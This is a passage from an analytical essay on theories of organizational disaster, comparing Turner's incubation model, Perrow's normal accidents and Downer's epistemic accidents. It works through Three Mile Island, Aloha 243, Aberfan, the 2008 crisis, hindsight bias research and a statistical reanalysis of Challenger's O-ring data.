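Turner and Vaughan studied hazards held by one organization, or by a few under contract to each other, such as the Coal Board's tip and NASA's shuttle. The mortgage build-up had no such owner. A broker earned more for placing a borrower in a costlier loan, and the lender sold the loan within weeks. A bank took a fee for packaging it, a rating agency took a fee for rating it, and the investor relied on the rating. Testimony from the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, described misaligned incentives among all these parties. The firms' beliefs and habits differed, so they don't explain why the firms all moved in the same direction. But every firm made money from the next loan and expected someone else to bear the loss.

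In such a case, a warning can reach the right person in a firm and still not stop the build-up. If Countrywide's executives had acted on their own memoranda, other lenders would have taken the borrowers. Only somebody with authority over all the firms could have stopped the lending, so the Fed's unused powers matter more to the argument than any banker's greed. The case also gives some support to the rivals to Perrow's view, because firms that use the same ratings and similar mathematical models can all make the same mistake without bad faith. The inquiry's majority said that too many of them "were thinking alike".

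The crisis also departs from Turner's sequence of stages at one point. In his model, a precipitating event exposes the hidden hazard and the harm follows at once. Here, thirteen months passed between the freezing of funds in August 2007 and the failure of Lehman. The freeze exposed only part of the hazard, and officials mistook that part for all of it, so a second, shorter incubation period occurred within the acute phase. The Treasury did not grasp how weak Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were until August 2008, a few weeks before the government took them over.

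By then ignorance was a poor excuse for the banks, because everyone in finance knew there was trouble. Yet several of the largest banks kept paying dividends through most of the thirteen months before Lehman failed. Any bank could have raised more capital, but doing so alone would have diluted its shareholders and suggested to lenders that it was in difficulty. The large banks could get round this by raising capital together. In October 2008, a month after Lehman's failure, the Treasury, with the Fed and the FDIC, pressed nine of the largest to take $125 billion of new capital at once, so that taking it would not mark any one of them as weak.

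## The view that some disasters give no readable warning

The Coal Board missed a warning, NASA grew used to one, and lenders before 2008 overrode several. But Perrow argued that some accidents, which he called system accidents, come without warning. He declined to apply this theory to the financial crisis. John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, has since described another kind of unforeseeable accident, in which engineers rely on well-tested knowledge that turns out to be wrong. If either theory applies to a disaster, investigators may still find a neglected memorandum, but nobody could have known beforehand that it mattered.

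### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* starts from the premise that nothing people build and run is perfect. Equipment breaks, operators make mistakes and procedures have gaps, so designers add alarms, buffers and backups. Occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way no designer anticipated, defeating the safeguards and baffling the operators. Perrow called the result a system accident, or a normal accident. "Normal" means that such accidents follow from the way a system is built, not that they are common.

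Two properties make a system prone to them.

- *Interactive complexity.* Parts affect each other in ways that are unplanned, hidden or hard to understand. Typically they sit close together, one part serves several functions, and operators rely on indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex, because trouble in one stage can turn up in the other. An assembly line is linear: a stoppage in the middle does not interact in surprising ways with a fault near the end.
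- *Tight coupling.* Events follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes, so nobody has time to step in. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, since a failing dam is hard to stop but easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take an absent teacher's class.

Complexity produces unexpected failures, and tight coupling spreads them before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow rated nuclear power stations high on both. He thought that accidents in mining, manufacturing and dams were mostly preventable failures of a single component, so Aberfan would not count as a system accident.

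There are too many possible combinations of failures for anyone to list the dangerous ones in advance. A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures, about 166 million sets of three and about 41 billion sets of four. Engineers can rule out most of these by studying how the parts connect, but in a complex system some of the connections are not on the drawings. Downer (2010) adds in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that every working plant has stuck valves, blown fuses and obscured warning lights at any given time. Before an accident, nothing distinguishes the few that will contribute to it from the rest.

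### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, in which four things went wrong. In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core and passes it to a second circuit of water.

1. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves that fed the second circuit, which stopped removing heat.
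2. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves on their pipes closed. A light in the control room showed this, but a tag hanging from the switch above covered it.
3. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped. (Downer writes that this valve failed to open, but it failed to close.)
4. An indicator light led the operators to think that the valve had closed.

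The operators then saw the water level rising in the tank that controlled the reactor's pressure. Steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water into the tank, even though the reactor as a whole was losing water. The operators had been trained not to let the tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency cooling. According to Perrow, more than half of the core melted, and all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

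Perrow stressed that the operators did what they had been trained to do, and that the plant's designers had not imagined that steam could make the readings so misleading. Three of the four failures had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. He thought the staff could easily have handled any one failure, but that no one could have foreseen how the four would interact.

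### The valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators also saw the water level rising and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and after about twenty minutes they realized that the valve was open and shut off the line. Nobody was hurt and the core was undamaged.

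Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, understood what could have happened at full power. In February 1978 he wrote memos urging the company to tell operators not to reduce emergency cooling too soon. By the time of the accident thirteen months later, the company had not passed this advice on to the power stations that used its reactors.

People who hold the incubation view count Davis-Besse as a missed precursor. They have a strong case, because the faulty valve and the misunderstanding that turned it into a disaster at Three Mile Island had both occurred at Davis-Besse first. The eight-minute delay in opening the closed backup valves had little effect on the damage in 1979, though the closed valves make the sequence look like a freak coincidence. Downer writes that if ten thousand identical reactors ran for a thousand years, probably not even one would fail in the same way as Three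 Mile Island. That may be true of the full combination of faults, but the valve fault and the misunderstanding, which did the damage, occurred at both plants within eighteen months.

Dunn picked out Davis-Besse before the 1979 accident, so it does not stand out only in hindsight. A better reply for Perrow is that if Babcock & Wilcox had sent out the warning, some other combination of failures would eventually have caused an accident at another plant. This may well be true, but it is a claim about what will eventually happen somewhere, and in making it Perrow would concede that the 1979 accident had a warning that at least one person could read.

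### How often Perrow thought system accidents occur

In a 1980s textbook that Bills and colleagues quote, Perrow wrote that most accidents in risky systems came from a major failure that someone could have prevented, and that "a substantial minority" came from small failures interacting. He later wrote that only a few disasters would be system accidents, and that the vast majority would have organizational and cultural causes. These estimates may not conflict, because the first covers accidents of all sizes and the second only disasters. He thought that people had made large, avoidable mistakes in the Challenger disaster, the 1984 toxic gas release at Bhopal in India, the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl and the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, so he did not count any of them as system accidents.

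Some of the system accidents Perrow identified in nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and shipping killed people, but he considered none of them catastrophic. He argued that a catastrophe also needs several other conditions, such as the right wind and a nearby population that has no warning. After Bhopal, the American government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over twenty years that could have been as deadly, but none was. Perrow's theory is therefore mainly about disasters that could happen, and the evidence for it comes from accidents that did not become catastrophes.

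He worried about such accidents even though they were rare, because he thought better management could not remove the danger. He recommended abandoning systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, cutting them back sharply, or redesigning them with simpler interactions and more slack. He accepted that managers could make matters worse. In his account, the purest system accident happens when nobody is under pressure to produce and nobody has done anything seriously wrong, but pressure to produce causes more small failures, which then have more chances to combine.

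### Turner and Perrow compared

Turner followed a disaster through the years before it. In his view, the danger grows as unnoticed events accumulate, so an organization that is about to have a disaster should differ from how it was ten years earlier. Perrow looked at how a system is put together at any one time, and in his view the organization need not have changed at all. Suppose that each of 400 reactors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious system accident every year. One will then occur somewhere about every two and a half years, and the reactor involved need not have a worse history than the others. If it ran for thirty quiet years first, those years were not an incubation period, because the risk was the same in each of them.

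Turner doubted that random errors alone could produce a large disaster, whereas Perrow thought that in a few technologies chance combinations of small failures could cause one.

Turner and Perrow made little use of each other's work. In a letter that Bills and colleagues reproduce, Perrow called Turner's work the earliest attempt to think about disasters in organizational terms, and "very useful and insightful". But he also said there was "not much in common". He wrote that Turner was strongest on culture and interested in disasters of every sort, while he himself was strongest on structure and interested only in a small set of very risky systems. He was more critical of a book that drew heavily on Turner, complaining that its general scheme treated everything as equally important.

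The 1997 edition of *Man-Made Disasters* acknowledged that its theory and Perrow's both trace accidents to unanticipated errors that interact. But it called Perrow's account too deterministic because he had derived it mainly from the technology. It also said that complexity and coupling were hard to use in analysis and probably not independent of each other. The criticism that they are hard to use is fair, because it is easy to call the Three Mile Island plant complex once you know about the accident, and Perrow gave no scale for comparing two plants before either has one.

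### Adding time to Perrow's theory

In 2009 Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile Perrow with high reliability theory, which explains how high-reliability organizations avoid accidents. Perrow had argued that risky systems need two incompatible kinds of control. Tight coupling calls for central control, because the response has to be fast and coordinated, while complexity calls for local control, because only the people close to the equipment can work out what it is doing. High reliability theorists reply that organizations can have both if staff make their own decisions but share the same training and priorities. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarizes Shrivastava and colleagues' argument, which was that both sides had ignored time.

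An organization starts out following its procedures closely, and its training and culture keep it safe. Over the years it drifts away from those procedures, much as in Dekker's account. Scott Snook, who studied the American military, called this practical drift. Then an emergency or an unusual mission requires everyone to act together by the written rules. They can no longer do so, and small failures combine into a system accident. Snook studied a 1994 case in which two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather. More than 1,000 earlier missions had gone without such a mistake.

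Perrow rejected the proposal. According to *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a reply to him, he objected that system accidents are inevitable even in organizations that follow high reliability practices, and that complexity and coupling do not depend on how long a system has been running. He also held that the misuse of power explained some accidents, and that high reliability theory could not explain the accidents his own theory covered.

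Shrivastava and colleagues describe convincingly how a safe organization can become unsafe, but they do not answer Perrow, whose theory was about systems that can fail without having changed. Three Mile Island supports his theory. The reactor had been in commercial operation for only three months, which left little time for drift, and the operators made the accident worse by following their training. If there was a build-up, it was in the industry rather than the plant, during the eighteen months in which the lesson of Davis-Besse failed to reach other plants.

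Perrow overstated his case on one point, because complexity and coupling do change over the years, through redesign and adaptation as well as drift. He himself wrote in an encyclopedia article that air traffic control became more loosely coupled after it introduced separation rules and narrow routes, and that most complex systems found ways to become simpler or looser as they matured.

Shrivastava and colleagues also argued that an inevitable accident may not matter in practice if it is unlikely to happen within the system's working life. Whether it matters depends on how many systems someone is responsible for. If a reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, its chance over forty years is about 4 per cent, which its owner might accept. A regulator responsible for 400 such reactors should expect about sixteen accidents in the same period.

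### Epistemic accidents and Aloha 243

Perrow held that if one part fails and damages others in predictable ways, better testing and inspection could have prevented the accident. Downer thinks this overestimates what tests can do. Engineers cannot test a machine in every condition it will face, so they have to decide which conditions matter using the same theory that the test is meant to check. He calls an accident epistemic if it happens because a technical assumption was wrong, even though people had good reasons to believe it.

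His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 with 95 people on board had just levelled off at 24,000 feet over Hawaii when 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore away. The rush of air swept out a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, the only person killed. The pilots landed the plane on Maui.

The skin of the aircraft was made of aluminium sheets that overlapped by about three inches. Boeing had glued the overlaps and fastened them with three rows of rivets, intending the glue to carry the load. On early 737s the glue often bonded badly. Salt water got between the sheets, corroded them and forced them apart, and the rivets had to carry the load. Fatigue cracks then started at many neighbouring rivet holes.

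Engineers knew that fuselages cracked, but they believed that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them. They also believed that a rupture would be safe, because metal straps divided the skin into panels 10 inches square. A tear would turn aside at the straps and open a flap, letting the air out without destroying the fuselage. The design allowed for tears up to 40 inches long. Boeing tested it by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as intended. Boeing also pressurized and depressurized a section 150,000 times, twice the design life, without producing a major crack.

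But the section that passed this fatigue test was new, dry and properly glued. Aloha's aircraft was 19 years old, had flown short hops through salt air and had made 89,680 flights, about 20 per cent more than its design life. The small cracks along one row of rivets quickly joined into one longer than 40 inches, and the straps did not stop it.

Downer concludes that Turner was wrong to assume that simplified beliefs always hide a warning signal, since there may be "nothing to mask". Engineers who looked at small cracks on a 737 before 1988 had no reason to expect them to lead to a catastrophe. The table below adds the neglected signals that Turner, Vaughan and others describe to Downer's comparison of epistemic and system accidents.

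| | System accident | Epistemic accident | Neglected signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Small failures that interact | A well-supported belief that is wrong | Evidence of danger that people misread, accept or override |
| More likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | New designs and materials | Organizations that handle information badly or gain by carrying on |
| If nobody intervenes | Unlikely to happen again in the same way | Likely to happen again in similar machines | Likely to happen again |
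| What engineers learn | Little about the parts | That their theory was wrong | Mostly what somebody already knew |

In practice, an accident is epistemic, rather than the result of a neglected signal, if even somebody who had all the facts then on record could not have seen the danger. Downer, who now prefers the term "rational accidents", gave a clear example of a failure that was not epistemic in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, apparently because nobody had fitted the bolts. He considered the error avoidable because everyone knows that missing bolts are dangerous.

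### What people had already seen

Aloha 243 is much harder to place. The official investigators did not treat it as unforeseeable. The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, a summary of the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, blames the airline's maintenance programme for failing to detect the damage. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a review of the accident by the American aviation regulator, sets out the history of the joint:

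- *1970.* Airlines first reported corrosion in the overlaps, and Boeing advised sealing them, which only partly worked.
- *1972.* Boeing stopped using the glued design on new aircraft and told airlines to inspect the old ones for corrosion.
- *1974.* Reports began to come in that the straps meant to stop a tear were themselves coming unglued. Boeing added fatigue cracks to the inspections, although nobody had yet seen one in service.
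- *1987.* After airlines had found cracks at several joints, Boeing issued an alert that covered all the overlaps. The FAA made inspection compulsory only for the pair it thought most likely to crack. The joint that failed in 1988 was not one of these.

After the accident, investigators found bulging skin and popped rivets on almost every 737 in Aloha's fleet. They wrote that pilots and mechanics had come to accept the classic signs of corrosion "as a normal operating condition", which is close to Vaughan's normalization of deviance. Boeing had assessed the airline's maintenance and noted the poor state of its older aircraft, but it discussed its findings only with the airline, and the FAA's inspector was refused access to them. A passenger had seen a crack in the fuselage as she boarded but did not mention it to the crew.

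This evidence counts heavily against Downer's reading. Preventing the accident did not require the right theory of how cracks join up, because following Boeing's advice to inspect every overlap would have sent mechanics to the right place. They might still have missed the damage, since Aloha had already worked on one of the joints where inspection was compulsory, and investigators later found cracks there that a proper inspection should have detected.

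But Downer does explain why so few people were alarmed. The FAA had left the thin fuselage skin out of a special inspection programme for older aircraft because it assumed that any rupture would open a harmless flap that everyone would notice. Tests and years of flying had seemed to confirm this. According to the FAA's review, people across the industry knew about the corrosion and cracking but did not fully understand the implications, and airlines other than Aloha reported cracks once they looked. A reasonable but false belief had made real signals seem unimportant. This case combines Downer's account with Turner's, and such mixtures are probably more common than pure cases of either.

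Downer says that his argument doesn't depend on Aloha. Some well-supported beliefs are false, and some of these will cause accidents. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how many disasters are of this kind. The same reasoning limits how long such a danger can stay unforeseeable. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean, and investigators could not at first tell why. They traced the cause to metal fatigue around the windows only after another Comet broke up in April. The engineers could not have foreseen the danger from their theory, but by April they had one lost aircraft to learn from, and two if they had understood why a Comet broke up near Calcutta in May 1953.

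## Is the build-up real or an effect of hindsight?

People who describe an incubation period work backwards from a disaster. They know the outcome, they study a system that failed, and they can trace its history as far back as the records go. Any of these could make the years before a disaster look like a build-up, even if those years were ordinary.

Turner recognised some of this. In a passage that Bills and colleagues reproduce, he warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight. He also pointed out that inquiries tidy up ill-structured problems, which Perrow later described as a perverse barrier to learning. Between 1956 and 1965, Coal Board officials dealt with a farmer's boundary dispute, letters about slurry, blocked ditches and a slide at another colliery as ordinary work, with nothing to mark them as parts of one problem. The Aberfan Tribunal connected them afterwards,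 and readers of its report don't see the other letters the same officials received that came to nothing.

### How knowing the outcome changes judgment

People who know how an event turned out tend to overrate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff first demonstrated it in his doctoral work. In *Judgment and Decision Making* he recalls being influenced by Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which examined how people came to blame the naval commander for missing signals that were hard to distinguish from noise before the attack.

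*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original 1975 paper, describes three experiments. In the first, students read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group saw four possible outcomes and estimated the probability of each. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened. For three of these groups, the sentence was false. Fischhoff ran this six times with four events, which gave him 24 comparisons between students who had been told an outcome and students who had not.

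In all 24 cases, students who had heard an outcome rated it as more likely than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Students who read only the passage put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 per cent, while those who believed the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. News of a Gurkha victory raised the estimate for that outcome from 21.3 to 38.4 per cent. Hearing an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

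The outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One set of students who believed the British had won rated this sentence's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while classmates who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still overrated its likelihood by 9.2 points, only slightly less than before. In the last experiment, 94 students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew the outcome themselves guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

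Later research leaves little doubt that the bias exists, but its size is less certain. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review, mentions more than 800 scholarly papers, on topics from labour disputes and medical diagnoses to terrorist attacks. Exact repeats of the 1975 experiments are rarer. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) successfully repeated the second experiment with 890 people, finding a fairly large effect of 0.6 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failure may be an earlier version of the Brazilian study, since both also looked at symptoms of depression.

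Hindsight bias distorts judgments, so it weakens some evidence for incubation more than other evidence. It cannot have produced the council's letter about the Pantglas schools or Boisjoly's memorandum of July 1985, which are both dated before the disasters. But someone had to select those documents from the files by judging their relevance, and in the experiments such judgments shifted with the outcome. An investigator's verdict that the danger was obvious is weaker evidence, because people who try to set the outcome aside mostly fail. Fischhoff's review of the field, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, although helping them reconstruct what they knew at the time might.

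Hindsight can also distort testimony. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to forecast the results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When asked weeks or months later to recall their forecasts, people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Witnesses at an inquiry should therefore tend to remember being more worried than they were. But almost all the witnesses at the Aberfan inquiry denied having imagined such a slide. Either they were telling the truth, or fear of blame affected them more than hindsight did.

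Learning from an outcome can be sound reasoning. Fischhoff imagined a judge who had seen four wars like the Gurkha campaign, two of which the Gurkhas had won. On hearing of another Gurkha victory, the judge would be right to raise the estimate of their chances above 50 per cent. An engineer who concluded from Aberfan that tips on springs were more dangerous than anyone had thought was also reasoning well, provided he didn't conclude that he would have known it in 1965. It would be rash to apply the experimental figures directly to disasters, though, because students who did not know the ending gave even the least likely outcome in the first experiment an average estimate of 6.3 per cent, and disasters are far rarer than that.

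### Warnings at places where nothing happened

Perrow complained that accident researchers study only failed systems. Even an investigator without hindsight bias who did this could learn how often a warning came before a disaster, but not how often the same warning came and no disaster followed.

As an invented example, suppose there are 100,000 waste tips and 1 in 1,000 of them will fail disastrously. Neighbours complain about 90 per cent of the tips that will fail and about 30 per cent of the rest. A rarer sign, movement at the foot of the tip, occurs at 50 per cent of those that will fail and 0.1 per cent of the rest.

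| Sign (invented figures) | Among the 100 tips that will fail | Among the 99,900 that will not | Chance that a tip with the sign will fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours complain | 90 | 29,970 | 90 out of 30,060, or 0.3% |
| The foot moves | 50 | about 100 | 50 out of about 150, or 33% |

An investigator who studied the 100 disasters would find complaints at 90 of them, and could accurately report that warnings had gone unheeded at almost every one. But a manager who receives a complaint is in charge of one of 30,060 tips with complaints, of which 90 will fail. The complaint raises his estimate of the chance of failure from 0.1 per cent to 0.3 per cent. If the foot of his tip moves, the estimate rises to 33 per cent.

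By Bayes' theorem, the odds of failure after seeing a sign are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of the sign at sites that will fail divided by its frequency at sites that won't. The ratio is 90/30, or 3, for complaints and 50/0.1, or 500, for movement at the foot. The investigator is likely to wrongly rank complaints as the more important sign, since he finds them at nearly every disaster and movement at only half.

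Several weak signs can together be strong evidence. Six independent signs as weak as the complaint would outweigh movement at the foot, since six 3s multiplied together make 729. But signs at one site are seldom independent. The flooding in Pantglas, the slurry and the council's letters all involved the same dirty water coming down the hillside, so counting each as a separate warning would exaggerate the danger.

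Turner's theory depends on warning signs being much more common before disasters than in organizations that never have one. If events at odds with accepted beliefs accumulate just as fast in those organizations, they are an ordinary feature of large organizations, and noticing them would not help anyone predict a disaster. Turner's method could not rule this out because the 84 inquiry reports he studied covered only failures, so he could not tell how often the same signs appeared elsewhere.

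Some evidence suggests that warning signs are also common in systems that have not failed. Safety researchers have found normalization of deviance in every sector they examined. Almost every 737 in Aloha's fleet had visible signs of corrosion in 1988, but only one came apart. This comparison isn't quite fair to Turner, because a system that has not failed may be at an earlier point in the same process. Some of the other aircraft might have come apart later if nobody had repaired them.

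### Which signs at Aberfan meant something

Without a count of signs at the other tips, sorting those at Aberfan by their likelihood ratio is a matter of judgment. But the ratio is almost exactly 1 for the absence of a tipping policy, because the Coal Board had no policy for any of its tips. The Tribunal called this absence the basic cause of the disaster, and it may well have been, but it could not have shown that Tip 7 was more dangerous than the others. The same is probably true of much of what inquiries call the organizational causes of a disaster. Such conditions explain why nobody acted, and correcting them may prevent the next disaster, but they can't be used to predict where it will happen.

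Complaints about floods and slurry were probably weak signs too, since dirty water was common in mining valleys. The stream and springs under Tip 7 were probably a stronger sign. Bishop's team found wet hillsides under the two earlier flow slides they compared with Tip 7, but the record has no count of sound tips on similar ground.

The strongest signs were movements of the tip itself, namely the slip in 1963 and the creeping toe and sinking top in 1966. Most tips cannot have behaved like this. Still, Tip 7 stood for three years after the 1963 slip. Bishop's team thought that each of the contributing factors could cause a slip that was not disastrous, so slips must have been more common than flow slides. A figure of 33 per cent might be much too high for a tip that had slipped once.

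This leaves Turner with a narrower but better claim than the one the inquiry report suggests. Men on the tip saw large movements, and officials mistook the 1963 slip for a run of tailings. The misunderstanding at the centre of his theory therefore concerned a sign that did distinguish this tip from most others.

### Where an incubation period begins

An analyst could date the start of the build-up at Aberfan to 1966, when the tip was visibly moving, or to 1963, when it slipped. Earlier candidates are 1958, when the colliery put Tip 7 on a stream; 1944, when Tip 4 slid; 1939, when an engineer wrote the memorandum that ended up in a drawer; and 1927, when Professor Knox lectured in Cardiff. Turner later wrote, in a passage that Bills and colleagues reproduce, that most accidents have at least six or seven starting points, all of which matter.

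In a discussion of disaster theories on the Substack site ccrm90, a commenter asked what rule an analyst should use to decide how far back to trace a disaster. He compared the problem to that of the Second World War, which is conventionally dated from 1939 to 1945 but can also be treated as part of a series of conflicts from 1931 to 1953. The blogger agreed that such periods are somewhat arbitrary, and said that in his dissertation on the French labour movement he had kept going further back in search of relevant conditions.

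The objection is serious. If analysts can always find an earlier beginning, no case could disprove the theory that disasters build up over many years, and comparisons of how long build-ups last are meaningless. The build-up to the Three Mile Island accident lasted three months if counted within the reactor's own history, from the start of commercial operation, but eighteen months if counted within the industry's history, from the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

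The likelihood ratio suggests a rule for how far back to trace an incubation period. The period could begin when someone could first have observed a sign that is much more common at sites that later fail than at other sites. At Aberfan this would be November 1963 at the latest, or 1958 if tips on streams failed far more often than others. The Comet airliner would have had no incubation period before its first unexplained break-up. The rule dates the warning rather than the physical hazard, which at Aberfan began whenever the water started to collect. Analysts could still disagree about how often a sign precedes failure, but they could check by counting cases.

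### The O-ring record before the launch

The Challenger accident allows a better test, because NASA had inspected the seals after flights that went well. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published an analysis that used only data from before the accident. W. H. Cherry's *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students at the University of Waterloo, reprints their introduction.

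The participants in the teleconference had left the undamaged flights off their chart because they thought those flights added no information about temperature. The seven remaining points formed a rough U, so people concluded that the flight history showed no effect of temperature. Cherry wonders whether they would have read the chart correctly if the flight at 75°F had come back with one damaged ring instead of two.

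Leaving out the undamaged flights is the same mistake as studying only disasters. *Space Shuttle Explosion*, by a company that teaches statistics, calls it selection bias and allows that it may have been innocent for some of those involved and wilful for others. The Presidential Commission pointed out that the four coldest of the 24 flights were all among the seven with damage. There are 10,626 ways to pick four flights from 24, and 35 of them fall entirely within the damaged seven, so if temperature made no difference, the chance of this pattern was about 1 in 300. Anyone could have worked this out by hand that evening, although the figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the cutoff just above the four coldest flights was chosen after seeing the results.

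A more thorough method, logistic regression, fits a curve for the chance of damage at each temperature. After the accident a committee fitted one to the field joints on 23 of the flights, in the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*. It stressed that its limited knowledge of the joint made the result no more than an illustration of the method. When crews had checked the seals at the usual 200 pounds per square inch, the chance *p* that hot gas would erode a given primary ring was:

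*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(8.3 − 0.17*t*))

Here *t* is the temperature of the joint in degrees Fahrenheit. The curve gives each ring about a 1 per cent chance of erosion at 75°F, 33 per cent at 53°F and 95 per cent at 31°F, the joint temperature that engineers expected for Challenger. After allowing for temperature, the committee found no significant effect of leak-check pressure on these joints. It thought this curious, because people had blamed the high pressure for making holes in the putty.

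Erosion alone would not have destroyed the shuttle. For a joint to fail, gas also had to get past the primary ring and then the secondary ring. The committee worked through these steps.

- *Gas passes the eroded primary ring.* This had happened to 7 of 24 eroded rings, or 29 per cent, which makes the chance that a given primary ring would fail at 31°F about 28 per cent.
- *The gas erodes the secondary ring.* This had happened in 2 of 7 cases.
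- *The secondary ring fails.* No secondary ring had ever failed, so there was no frequency to use, and the committee left the figure open.

Using the committee's other figures, the chance of losing at least one of the shuttle's six field joints would be about 13 per cent if 30 per cent of eroded secondary rings failed, and about 5 per cent if 10 per cent failed. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F to be at least 13 per cent, and calculated that waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have cut it to around 2 per cent.

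These estimates depend on extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call this an enormous extrapolation. Two of the original statisticians had already discussed the problem in a 1991 exchange, Hoadley, Lavine and Dalal's *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated With Space Shuttle O-Ring Data*. The committee's 90 per cent interval for the chance of erosion at 31°F ran from 50 to 100 per cent. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* compares two published versions of the data that disagree, probably because they count slightly different things. Thiokol's bench test, in which cold rubber failed to spring back, is separate evidence that risk at least rises as temperature falls, as the curve shows.

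### Whether the engineers could have done the analysis

Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* that Thiokol's engineers were at fault for presenting their case badly. He objected that their charts listed the damage by launch date and not by temperature, which hid the likelihood of O-ring trouble in a launch below 66°F (Vice, *Could Better Data Design Have Prevented Challenger*). Boisjoly, who had argued against the launch, contested the charge with the ethicist Wade Robison and others, first in a 1996 lecture and then in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002). Vice also reports a critic's objection that Tufte's redrawn graph was inaccurate.

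Tufte is right that the information needed for a simple comparison existed, but it is less clear whether the engineers could have assembled it in time. They already had temperatures for the damaged flights, but they would have needed to add those for the undamaged flights in the few hours they had to prepare that evening. They would also have needed to see that flights without damage were evidence. This is obvious to a statistician, but evidently nobody on the call that night saw it, whether they were for or against the launch. It seems unfair to blame Boisjoly in particular for an oversight that his opponents shared and had just as much reason to correct.

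A calculation might not have changed the decision. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis and quotes the agency's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby: "Statistics don't count for anything." Yet Marshall's staff had pressed Boisjoly to quantify the effect of cold, which this kind of analysis would have done.

The 1989 analysis deals with the hindsight objection better than any inquiry can, although not completely. It used only data available before the launch, but the three statisticians knew which part had failed. A statistician in January 1986 would have had to consider the whole shuttle and many possible causes besides temperature. The objection has little force for the night before the launch, because Thiokol's engineers singled out the seals and the cold that evening and had linked the two in writing almost a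 year earlier.

The 13 per cent estimate also counts against seeing the explosion as inevitable. At that level of risk, Challenger would probably have returned safely and Mulloy would have had a 25th success to cite, but the launch would have been just as unwise. The cold made the danger only about six or seven times as great, compared with the ratio of 500 in the invented example. Because the risk was already near 2 per cent, however, even a modest sign was enough to justify waiting for the afternoon or the next day.

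### Comparisons that would settle it

To find out how often warning signs are not followed by disaster, researchers have to include cases where no disaster occurred. They could match each tip that flowed with several of similar age, size and ground that stayed in place, and list the warning signs at each up to the same date. Bishop's team compared Tip 7 with Cilfynydd and Tip 4, but both of those had slid. A matched study would need records like those the Coal Board compiled on all its tips after the Tribunal.

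The people scoring the signs must not know which tips failed, since students in Fischhoff's experiments could not ignore an outcome even when he asked them to. They should also count only warnings written down before the disaster, for both failed and sound tips. A tribunal that questions witnesses for 76 days will find far more at a failed tip than a researcher will find in the files of a sound one, which would make the failed tip seem to have had more warnings only because someone looked harder.

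In a book on Turner's theory, Mike Lauder asks whether managers could have identified the factors behind a failure without hindsight, and he reworks the theory as a tool for foresight. His full worked example, however, draws on Frank Stech's application of the theory to a case whose outcome was already known, so it cannot show that the tool works in advance.

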